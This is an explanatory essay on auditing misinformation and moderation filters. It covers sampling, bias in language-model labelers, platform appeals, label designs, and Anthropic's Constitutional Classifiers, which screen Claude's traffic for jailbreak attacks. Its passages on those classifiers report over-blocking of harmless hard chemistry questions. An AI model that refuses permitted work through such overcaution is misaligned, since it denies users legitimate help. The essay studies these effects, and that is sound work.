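The filter lets 95% of true posts through, yet 86% of the posts it blocks are true, because true posts outnumber false ones by 99 to 1.

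The auditor doesn't know these numbers and has to estimate them. A random sample of 500 posts from the whole million would include only about 29 blocked ones. It is better to draw one random sample from the blocked posts and another from those the filter let through. If a share p of n randomly chosen posts turns out to be true, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.86 and n = 500, the margin of error is 3 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same if the platform had blocked 57 million posts instead of 57,500.

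The sample of blocked posts also provides most of the information needed to estimate the block rate on true items. The platform's logs give the exact numbers of blocked and passed posts, and a modest sample of passed posts is enough to show that nearly all of them are true. If between 83% and 89% of the blocked posts are true, the block rate on true items must be between about 4.8% and 5.2%.

Missed false posts are much harder to count. A sample of 500 passed posts would contain about one, and an auditor who found one could conclude only that the filter catches between 43% and nearly 100% of false posts. For a better estimate, the auditor can sample more heavily among posts that scored just below the threshold and weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a post with a 1-in-10 chance counts as ten posts.

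### Judging the posts

As with a test set, the judges shouldn't know what the filter decided, so the auditor mixes the two samples and removes all scores, warnings and labels. The judges need everything else that affects a post's meaning, such as its date, author, images and the conversation around it. They also need time to investigate.

Even then, the judges won't be able to decide whether some posts are true. Suppose that of 500 blocked posts they find 350 true and 50 false, and can't decide about the other 100. Between 70% and 90% of the blocked posts are then true, before allowing for sampling error. An auditor who left out the undecided posts would report 87.5%, which relies on the risky assumption that these hard-to-check posts are true as often as the rest.

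### Topics, sources and new versions

The auditor should also estimate the block rate on true items and the share of blocked items that are true for each main topic and kind of source. This requires checking more items. If 500 blocked posts are spread evenly over ten topics, the margin of error for each topic is about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 3 would take about 500 posts per topic. An auditor with a small budget can choose a few topics in advance where mistakes seem likely, such as vaccine side effects.

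Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, point out that one post can affect the people who publish it, the people it is about, and the people looking for information. An audit that compares only publishers can therefore be misleading. Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources after complaints of bias. This may have reduced wrongful flags on those sources, but Neumann and colleagues argue that it left conservative readers more exposed to misinformation.

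The auditor can reuse the judges' verdicts by keeping them and the posts as a fixed test set, excluding both from the filter's training data, and running every new version of the filter on the posts. Any change in the block rate beyond the usual run-to-run variation must come from the filter. Signal detection analysis can help show whether the filter's threshold changed or its ability to tell true posts from false ones did. The auditor should still recheck old verdicts when the facts change, as happened with advice on masks.

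A frozen panel can't replace fresh samples. If the share of false posts on the platform fell from 1% to 0.5%, the same filter would block 53,750 posts, of which 93% would be true. The panel would correctly show that the filter hadn't changed, and only a fresh sample would show that its blocks had become less accurate.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

Fact-checking thousands of posts is expensive, so an auditor may have a language model judge them, after confirming on a few hundred posts that it usually agrees with people. A model can pass this check and still have a bias like Claude Haiku's against the word "you". Yue and Vance work out how such a bias distorts a trend, such as the change in toxicity from one level of reply to the next.

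Taking the crowd's labels as the truth, let TPR be the share of toxic comments that a labeler flags, and FPR the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Then

measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend + S_FP + S_TP.

S_FP measures how the labeler's false positives vary with the structure of the conversation, and S_TP does the same for its correct flags. If the chance of an error is the same everywhere in a conversation, both terms are zero on average, and the measured trend is a weaker version of the true one. If errors vary with the structure, these terms can create a false trend or reverse a real one.

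In an example from the paper, 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a thread. A labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments at each level. It wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments that open a thread, 6% one level down, and so on to 11% six levels down. Its labels match people's on about 91% of comments, yet they show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level when the true rate is constant.

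Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The labeler in the example has a kappa of 0.58, but even a kappa of 0.9 would not guarantee an accurate trend. On Yue and Vance's news comments, the crowd's labels show a fall of 0.12 points per level. A labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

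Those limits assume the worst possible placement of a labeler's errors. In the study, labelers with higher agreement usually caused less distortion, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. But on the news comments, the language models had kappas of only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. When seven of the models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted the trend most.

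The usual correction, dividing the measured trend by TPR − FPR, can increase the error. It undoes the weakening but also enlarges the other two terms. It turned Haiku's false rise of 0.93 points per level into one of 2.02.

The same equation applies to a difference between two groups, such as the share of false posts from two kinds of source. If a model labels true reports false more often when they come from small local sites than from national newspapers, it can make the local sites look less truthful even while agreeing with fact-checkers on most posts. Yue and Vance test for such errors by computing the trend using only the comments that people called non-toxic. Among these, Haiku's flags rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single human rater's rose by 0.01. The equivalent test for truth compares, across topics and sources, how often the model calls verified true posts false.

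### Letting a model choose what people check

Yue and Vance's own audit method, Threadsafe, uses the labeler to decide which comments people should label. It has five steps:

1. The labeler and several cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample.
3. A statistical model learns from these labels to predict how people would label each remaining comment.
4. People label more comments in four waves. The auditor picks these at random, but gives a higher chance to comments that could change the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. The model learns from the new labels before each wave.
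5. The auditor adds up the predictions for all comments and uses the human labels to correct the total.

If p is the predicted probability for a comment, Z is its human label (1 or 0) and π is its chance of being sampled, the corrected total is

sum of p over all comments + sum of (Z − p) / π over the sampled comments.

Suppose an auditor used this method to count false posts. The model gives each of 10,000 posts a 2% chance of being false, which predicts 200 false posts, but the real number is 500. The auditor checks a random tenth of the posts and on average finds 50 false ones where the model predicted 20. The correction is (50 − 20) / 0.1 = 300, which raises the estimate from 200 to 500.

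The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. Yue and Vance prove that this holds even if someone who knows the human labels chooses the labeler's scores to mislead the audit. Poor predictions only widen the margin of error. The proof covers totals and trends like the one above, but a ratio of two estimated totals, such as the block rate on true items, can have a small bias.

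For the trend in the news comments, the typical margins were:

| Human labels | Margin of error, in points per level |
|---|---|
| 250 | ± 1.34 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.54 |
| 8,000 | ± 0.16 |

In simulated audits of comments that people had already labeled, a thousand labels were enough to reject Haiku's rise of 0.93 points, but even 8,000 couldn't distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend. Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time in these simulations, even with 250 labels. With the same number of labels, the intervals of PPI++, an existing method that samples every comment with equal probability, contained the right answer 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case.

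Yue and Vance tested the method on human judgments such as toxicity and hate speech, so using verdicts about truth as the reference would extend it. The mathematics should carry over, because the correction doesn't depend on what the labels mean. One claim might take five minutes to check and another two days, but the paper's formula for choosing comments allows for this. Other things being equal, an item that takes four times as long to check is half as likely to be picked. But the audit would inherit any bias in the verdicts. If the fact-checkers tended to reject true reports from small clinics, Threadsafe's estimates would very precisely reflect those fact-checkers' beliefs, including their errors.

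### Two audits from outside

Outsiders can rarely sample a platform's deleted posts. The social network Bluesky is an exception because it publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app may hide the post or put a warning on it.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels from 2025. They sampled 1,000 labeled posts, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm, and 1,000 random posts from the whole network. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful, agreeing on 91% of posts (kappa 0.80), and a third resolved the disagreements.

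They considered 83.7% of the labeled posts harmful. The figure was 100% for posts labeled as pornography, 67% for "intolerant" and 51% for "rude". These posts were spread evenly over the categories, but most of the service's labels are for pornography, so the 83.7% understates its accuracy in ordinary use. Weighting each category by its number of labels raises the overall figure to about 95%.

Some of the apparent mistakes may also be the researchers' own. Nearly all the posts labeled "rude" were replies, which the researchers judged without seeing the rest of the conversation. They agreed with Bluesky on 91% of posts that opened a thread but only 72% of replies. The audit also excludes posts that had disappeared. Bluesky had attached 15.7 million labels to posts, but the researchers could retrieve the posts for only 10.7 million of those labels.

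The researchers found 27 harmful posts in the random sample, and Bluesky had labeled six of them, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the real share could be from about 10% to 40%. Bluesky had labeled none of the other 973 posts, so it probably labels fewer than 0.4% of harmless ones. A sample of this size gives a much more precise estimate of the rate of wrongful blocks than of the rate of misses, as in the example with a million posts.

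Twitch, a live video site, doesn't publish such a log, so Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, had to supply the messages themselves. They opened channels that only they could see, had automated accounts post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, and recorded which comments AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter, held back.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. The share of harmless comments blocked ranged from 2% to 41% across datasets, and was highest for a dataset designed to fool hate-speech classifiers.

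The researchers also tested what AutoMod was reacting to. They replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments that it had let through, and it then blocked every one. They also took 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences that contained them. Twitch's guidelines allow such uses, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

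AutoMod evidently relied heavily on particular words. The researchers built every sentence around a phrase likely to trigger it, so the 89.5% does not estimate how often it blocked harmless chat. The Bluesky audit drew on real traffic, which makes it better than the Twitch audit for estimating rates, though worse for finding causes. The Twitch tests ran from December 2024 to January 2025, and the tool may have changed since.

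Neither study checked whether the posts were true. Similar private channels, filled with verified claims, could be used to audit a filter that uses only the text. They would be less suitable for a filter that also uses information about who is posting, because Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts and they had to create 30.

### What appeals can reveal

Platforms already have some evidence of their mistakes in the decisions they reverse on appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a decision with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them.

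In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the reports of very large platforms that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46.2% for TikTok and 93.5% for the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Many of these cases concern products, nudity or spam, not whether a statement was true.

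The 39% figure also isn't an estimate of how many decisions were wrong, because people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose 2,000 people appeal after the filter described earlier blocks 57,500 posts, 49,500 of them true, and the platform restores 800 of the appealed posts, or 40%. Applying that rate to every blocked post would suggest 23,000 mistakes, less than half the real number. With a more accurate filter, the same calculation could give far too high a number if most appeals came from people whose posts were true.

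Some authors never learn that a platform has demoted their post, and others don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Appealing can also be risky. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions in the same half-year for "manifestly unfounded complaints", nearly all on YouTube.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using successful appeals to set a minimum for the number of mistaken removals instead of estimating it. If a platform reversed R of its D removals because those removals broke its own rules, it made at least R mistakes, regardless of who chose to appeal. The true number may be higher because some mistaken removals may never be appealed.

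Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, makes a million removals and later reverses 47,000 of them. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Some reversals may be favours to users or rest on new evidence, but the conclusion holds unless these make up more than 36% of the 47,000. The reversals must also come from the same million removals, because a count of all reversals in a calendar month could include removals made earlier.

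This check can expose a bad filter, but a bad filter can also pass it. In the example with 57,500 blocked posts, the 800 reversals are 1.4% of the blocks, which meets a 3% target even though 86% of the blocked posts are true. "Wrong" here also means wrong under the platform's own policy, so if the policy forbids posts from badly rated publishers, a reviewer can correctly reject an appeal over a true post.

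Independent dispute bodies don't solve this problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre judges whether platforms followed their own policies. Where it could review a removed post, it disagreed with the platform 52% of the time. But only 12 of those cases concerned posts removed as misinformation, and it sided with the platform in all 12. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the real rate of disagreement could be as high as about a quarter.

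High success rates at this stage may also overstate how often platforms removed material by mistake. Maynard found that 85.5% of the disputes that such bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of all decisions went to the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. If other bodies handle missing content in the same way, it may account for much of the 85.5%.

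A sudden rise in successful appeals about one topic gives an auditor good reason to take a larger random sample of posts on that topic, including posts whose authors never appealed.

### What European law makes public

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions in a public database. For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million of these explanations, which eight large social networks had submitted for the second half of 2025. The entries contain details such as the grounds for a decision, but not the post or a way to find it. An outsider can therefore count removals but can't check whether any removed posts were true.

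Platforms must also publish summary reports. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), very large platforms must do so twice a year, and the first reports in a common format appeared in early 2026. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness across the eight networks, and found that some networks' reports conflicted with their entries in the database.

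The reports must include a figure for the accuracy of automated moderation and explain how the platform obtained it. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, the law doesn't define accuracy or require platforms to set a target in advance. A platform could calculate accuracy from the outcomes of complaints, in which case comparing the figure with successful appeals wouldn't be an independent check.

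The Act does allow approved researchers to request further data, which might let them draw the random samples an audit needs. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial barriers to using this right.

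## Which label designs keep a filter closer to truth?

An audit can show that a filter blocks too many true posts, but if the filter already predicts its labels perfectly, only different labels can improve it.

Researchers and companies have tried or proposed five main designs, mostly without measuring how many true statements the resulting filters block.

| Design | Has anyone measured the block rate on true items? |
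|---|---|
| Separate labels for falsity, misleadingness and harm | Apparently not |
| Verdicts on single claims, with evidence, a date and an expiry | Apparently not |
| True training examples that resemble false ones | Yes, for news articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased |
| Written criteria that a language model applies | Apparently not, but companies have measured how often such filters block harmless requests |
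| Agreement between people who usually disagree | Only roughly, with an AI system's verdicts standing in for the truth |

### One question at a time

Under the first design, annotators judge falsity, misleadingness and harm separately, and a written rule turns their answers into an action. Suppose they find the following:

| Question | How to find out | Answer for the nurse's post |
|---|---|---|
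| Is it false? | Call the clinic | No |
| Does it mislead? | Ask a sample of readers what they concluded | 30% think the vaccine is dangerous |
| Could it cause harm? | Ask the same readers what they plan to do | 5% would now skip the vaccine |

Suppose also that the platform deletes posts that are both false and harmful, adds context to true posts that mislead more than a quarter of readers, and leaves everything else alone. The nurse's post then stays up, with a note that some people faint after any injection. To delete misleading posts too, the platform would have to change the rule, and outsiders could see the change if the rule is public.

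In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, annotators labelled 100 of the 900 true posts as misinformation. Suppose they labelled 70 of these because the posts might discourage vaccination, and the other 30 because they wrongly believed the posts were false. A filter that perfectly predicts the single misinformation label would block 11% of the true posts, while one that perfectly predicts a separate label for falsity would block 3.3%.

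Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, built a system of this kind for harmful content. GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, without knowing how the researchers would use the scores. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into verdicts. A text counted as having a harmful intention if

harmful theme > 3, approval > 3, and approval − neutrality > 2.

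The conditions on approval protect accurate reporting. A news report about a murder has a harmful theme, but it is neutral and doesn't approve of the killing.

Five people judged 200 of the texts, many chosen because they were hard. Their majority verdict on intention matched the formula's 84% of the time, while any two judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time on average. The study supports combining separate labels by formula, but none of its six features records whether a text is true, so it doesn't show that this method keeps a filter from blocking true posts.

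Asking labelers three questions takes more work than asking one, and finding out whether a post misleads requires readers. The formula that combines the answers may also be stricter than anyone intended, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who only describe features produce more violations than people who apply the rule. A platform can check for this by comparing the formula's results with the judgments of people who know the rule.

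### Verdicts with a date

Fact-checkers could also record more about each claim. An entry from early 2021 might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory |
| Verdict | Undetermined |
| Evidence | Links to the investigations so far |
| Date | March 1, 2021 |
| Expires | June 1, 2021, or when an investigation reports |

Verdicts on this subject did change. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) reports that PolitiFact withdrew its original fact-check from its database and revised its assessment to "widely disputed". Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship. A filter trained on an old verdict keeps applying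 it until somebody notices the revision, and an expiry date on the label forces somebody to check for one.

An "undetermined" value lets builders include open questions in the training data. If they leave such questions out, the filter will still score posts about them, based on the settled claims those posts resemble. Thibault and colleagues used four values when they merged the labels of many datasets: true, false, mixed and unknown.

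The platform also has to decide what to do with undetermined claims. If it blocks them, this design could cause the filter to block more true claims, because most claims that later prove true are still undetermined early on, as the LiveFact test showed.

The main drawback of expiring verdicts is repeated work. A platform with 10,000 verdicts that expire after six months would have to recheck about 55 a day, though it could let verdicts on well-settled claims last longer.

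Thibault and colleagues found that only a small fraction of datasets include dates, and recommend that future datasets include them. Researchers could test expiry dates by replaying an archive of verdicts in order, training one filter with expiry and one without, and counting the true posts each blocks.

### True examples that look false

Su and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for any of the designs. Their detectors flagged far fewer of ChatGPT's true paraphrases once the training data included such paraphrases.

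Anthropic has tested a similar idea on a filter for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model then wrote training examples for both, and the researchers added translations and paraphrases of these examples.

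Adding examples of allowed subjects to the training data made the classifiers more than 40% better at catching attacks, even though the data already included a general pool of harmless text. The researchers had capped the false alarm rate, and under such a cap, a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students' questions, so it misses more attacks. A platform could instead use the improvement to block fewer harmless questions while catching the same number of attacks.

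The researchers also found in early experiments that they could reduce false alarms by looking for subjects that one version of the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining. The builders of a misinformation filter could do the same with blocked posts that somebody had verified as true.

Paired examples go further by placing a true statement beside a false one in nearly the same words, like Meta's two health headlines. The model then can't separate them by topic or tone. But near copies are easy to get wrong. Sharma and colleagues left out one batch of supposedly harmless examples because they were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise to the training data.

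The true examples also need to come from the same kinds of sources as the false ones. In the project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues studied, about 95% of the claims were labelled misinformation. The team decided against adding articles from trusted news outlets, because a model might learn to recognise those articles instead of learning what makes a claim true. Posts that people doubted and someone later confirmed would work better.

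### Does a model follow the criteria it is given?

A platform can also write its criteria down and have a language model apply them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do this or fall back on a general sense of what is harmful. They gave four models the same texts under three criteria, one at a time:

- Appearance: does the text contain prominent offensive language, apart from mild, joking or quoted words?
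- Intention: does the author support something harmful, as opposed to reporting, quoting or criticising it?
- Demonstration: does the text itself contain usable instructions or details that somebody could imitate?

A question about how to kill a person and get away with it shows a harmful intention but gives no instructions, so it should be flagged under the intention criterion but not the demonstration criterion. Llama 3.1 flagged it under both.

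The table shows how often each model got both verdicts right when the intention and demonstration criteria required different ones.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and a model that ignored the criterion and always repeated its verdict would score zero. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, all four models scored below 25%.

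The models partly followed the criteria. When the appearance and demonstration criteria required different verdicts on Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got both right 80% of the time. But under the appearance criterion, the models often flagged mild, joking or quoted words despite instructions to excuse them.

The reference verdicts came from the formulas and GPT-4.1's scores, and an error in either verdict of a pair makes a correct model look wrong. Newer models may also do better. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that a model told to judge only falsity will ignore tone.

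Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best when they started from a language model without Anthropic's usual training in being helpful and harmless. They suggest that this training leaves a model with tendencies, such as treating all talk of explosives as harmful, that conflict with a narrower definition of harm.

A platform can test its own filter the same way, by running the nurse's post under two policies. The post should stay up under "block false claims about vaccines" and come down under "block posts that may discourage vaccination". If the model gives the same result both times, it isn't following the policy.

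OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version got 46.3% of items right when applying several policies at once, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5 Thinking at 43.2%. An item counts as right only if every verdict on it is right, so a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get only 47% of items right.

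A clear policy also doesn't supply facts. On a test of short factual questions, the larger version, without web access, answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly.

Reading a policy for every item also takes a lot of computing. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning. It often starts a new product with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so a filter of this kind may block harmless material most often in its first weeks.

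Newer guard models are smaller and can identify which rule a text broke, which makes their verdicts easier to check. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that judges whether AI agents have broken user-written policies. It was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so a developer can't assume it will be as accurate on a new policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read their policy from the prompt, includes a prompt format in which the model gives a risk score from 0 to 100. With a score instead of a bare verdict, a platform can adjust its threshold for blocking text.

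### How often constitutional classifiers block harmless questions

Anthropic's classifiers are trained on examples written from the constitution, so they don't have to read it each time. Sharma and colleagues measured how often they blocked harmless material:

| Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
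| 1,000 users' chemistry questions | 3.4%, on top of Claude's own refusals |
| Easier chemistry exam questions | 1.5% |
| Very hard chemistry exam questions | 26% |

The classifier would therefore have blocked a student working through the hardest questions far more often than the average user. The researchers think it didn't know enough chemistry to recognise that these questions were safe. When they compared classifiers of different sizes that caught attacks equally well, the larger ones generally blocked fewer chemistry questions.

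The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flags only 0.05% of real traffic. A detector that needs very little computing reads the chatbot's internal activity, screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The detector can't refuse anything, so its false alarms only add some computing. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that reads every exchange in full. But very hard chemistry questions are a tiny part of ordinary traffic, so the system could flag them at a much higher rate than the 0.05% average.

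These classifiers look for dangerous information, much of which is true. The figures show how precisely a filter can follow a narrow written definition, but a filter for false claims can't recognise most falsehoods from the text alone.

### Agreement between opponents

To limit the influence of partisan raters, X displays a Community Note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

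Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the scoring. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful", and the system models it as

rating = μ + h + i + f · g.

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, h is the rater's general generosity, and i is the note's helpfulness. The product f · g measures how well the rater's viewpoint f matches the note's viewpoint g. The system picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the version the researchers analysed, X displayed a note if i was at least 0.40.

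Suppose that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ignoring the penalty, two notes would score as follows:

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Average rating | g | i | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 people, all "helpful" | 10 people, all "not helpful" | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 80% of 50 people "helpful", the rest "not helpful" | The same | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

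Note A has the higher average, but the model puts much of its support down to shared viewpoint.

Wack and Warren found a displayed note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. By Grok's verdicts, about a fifth of the posts with a displayed note were true. If a displayed note counts as a block, the system rarely blocked posts judged true, but it missed 93% of those judged false. Displayed notes were also slow, typically appearing 7.3 hours after the first person had asked Grok.

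The system also displays only notes that cast doubt on a post. Wack and Warren checked X's published code and found that both rules for promoting a note to display exclude notes that call a post "not misleading", while the rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds. Contributors had written 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in the sample. Raters called these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post. X says it plans to make "not misleading" notes eligible for display eventually. For now, a filter trained only on displayed notes gets no examples of posts confirmed as true.

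The incentives for raters may also weaken the design. In September 2022, X began to tie people's right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after:

| | Notes rated helpful enough to display, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The share of notes that appeared rose for both controversial topics and other topics, partly because X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time as the change. From the twelve weeks before the change to the twelve weeks after, the share rose by about 9 percentage points more for other topics, though the margin of error runs from 1.5 to 16.

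Raters with minority viewpoints also moved towards the majority and rated relatively fewer controversial notes. This is consistent with raters protecting their right to take part, but the comparison can't rule out other causes. If that was their motive, the ratings no longer show independent agreement between opponents, because some raters are guessing what the others will say.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent after adjusting for their viewpoint, whether or not they side with the majority. The weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. They had no verified facts to test it against, and a rater can be consistently wrong. Even an ideal version would measure which notes both sides accept, and both sides may reject a true statement that neither likes.

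### Checking the data before training

With any design, builders can check the labels for faults before they train the final filter. Thibault and colleagues propose a routine called *evaluation quality assurance*. Researchers run the tests for revealing words, revealing dates and uncheckable claims, then read at least 25 random items that a model got right and 25 that it got wrong, comparing the text, the label and the model's output. They should then report any problems they couldn't rule out. Builders can use a quick trial model for these checks.

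Reading as few as 25 supposed errors can reveal whether faulty labels are common. Experts read GPT-4's disagreements with the labels in three datasets and found its reasoning valid in 38% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset. In one case, GPT-4 had objected to the claim "Vietnam is a place" because Vietnam is a country. At those rates, someone who read 25 disagreements would expect to find valid reasoning in about 10 to 14 of them. The check is much weaker for rare faults. If bad labels caused only 5% of the disagreements, a random sample of 25 would include none of those 28% of the time.

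It also makes sense to read 25 blocked items from each sensitive topic, since a random sample of all the filter's errors might contain no reports of vaccine side effects.

### Who decides what is true?

All of these designs still rely on somebody's judgment. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues watched such judgments being made in a project where social scientists worked for about eight months with data scientists who were building a misinformation detector from the verdicts of 115 fact-checking organisations.

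The data scientists had to fit the organisations' many rating scales into a few categories. They filed "half true" under misinformation, dropped inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure", and kept only claims on which all the fact-checkers agreed. Each choice is defensible, but another team could have chosen differently and built a filter that blocked different posts. The study concludes that no misinformation classifier can be neutral.

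It recommends that builders who use experts or fact-checkers publish their choices and the reasons for them, update labels when verdicts change, compare models trained on different fact-checkers' verdicts, and report how uncertain the results are. Someone who disagrees with labeling "half true" posts as misinformation can then retrain the filter without that choice and see which posts it no longer blocks.

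The objection is also much stronger for some labels than for others. People with very different politics could call the clinic and agree on whether three patients fainted, but they might never agree on whether the post is too discouraging to leave up. If raters label the two questions separately, their disagreement about the second at least won't decide the answer to the first.

For harder claims, it can help to train separate filters on two fact-checking organisations' verdicts. If the filters disagree about a post, the platform can treat it as undetermined and send it to a person. Comparing the filters can't reveal a mistake that both organisations share, so the platform still needs random audits of blocked posts.
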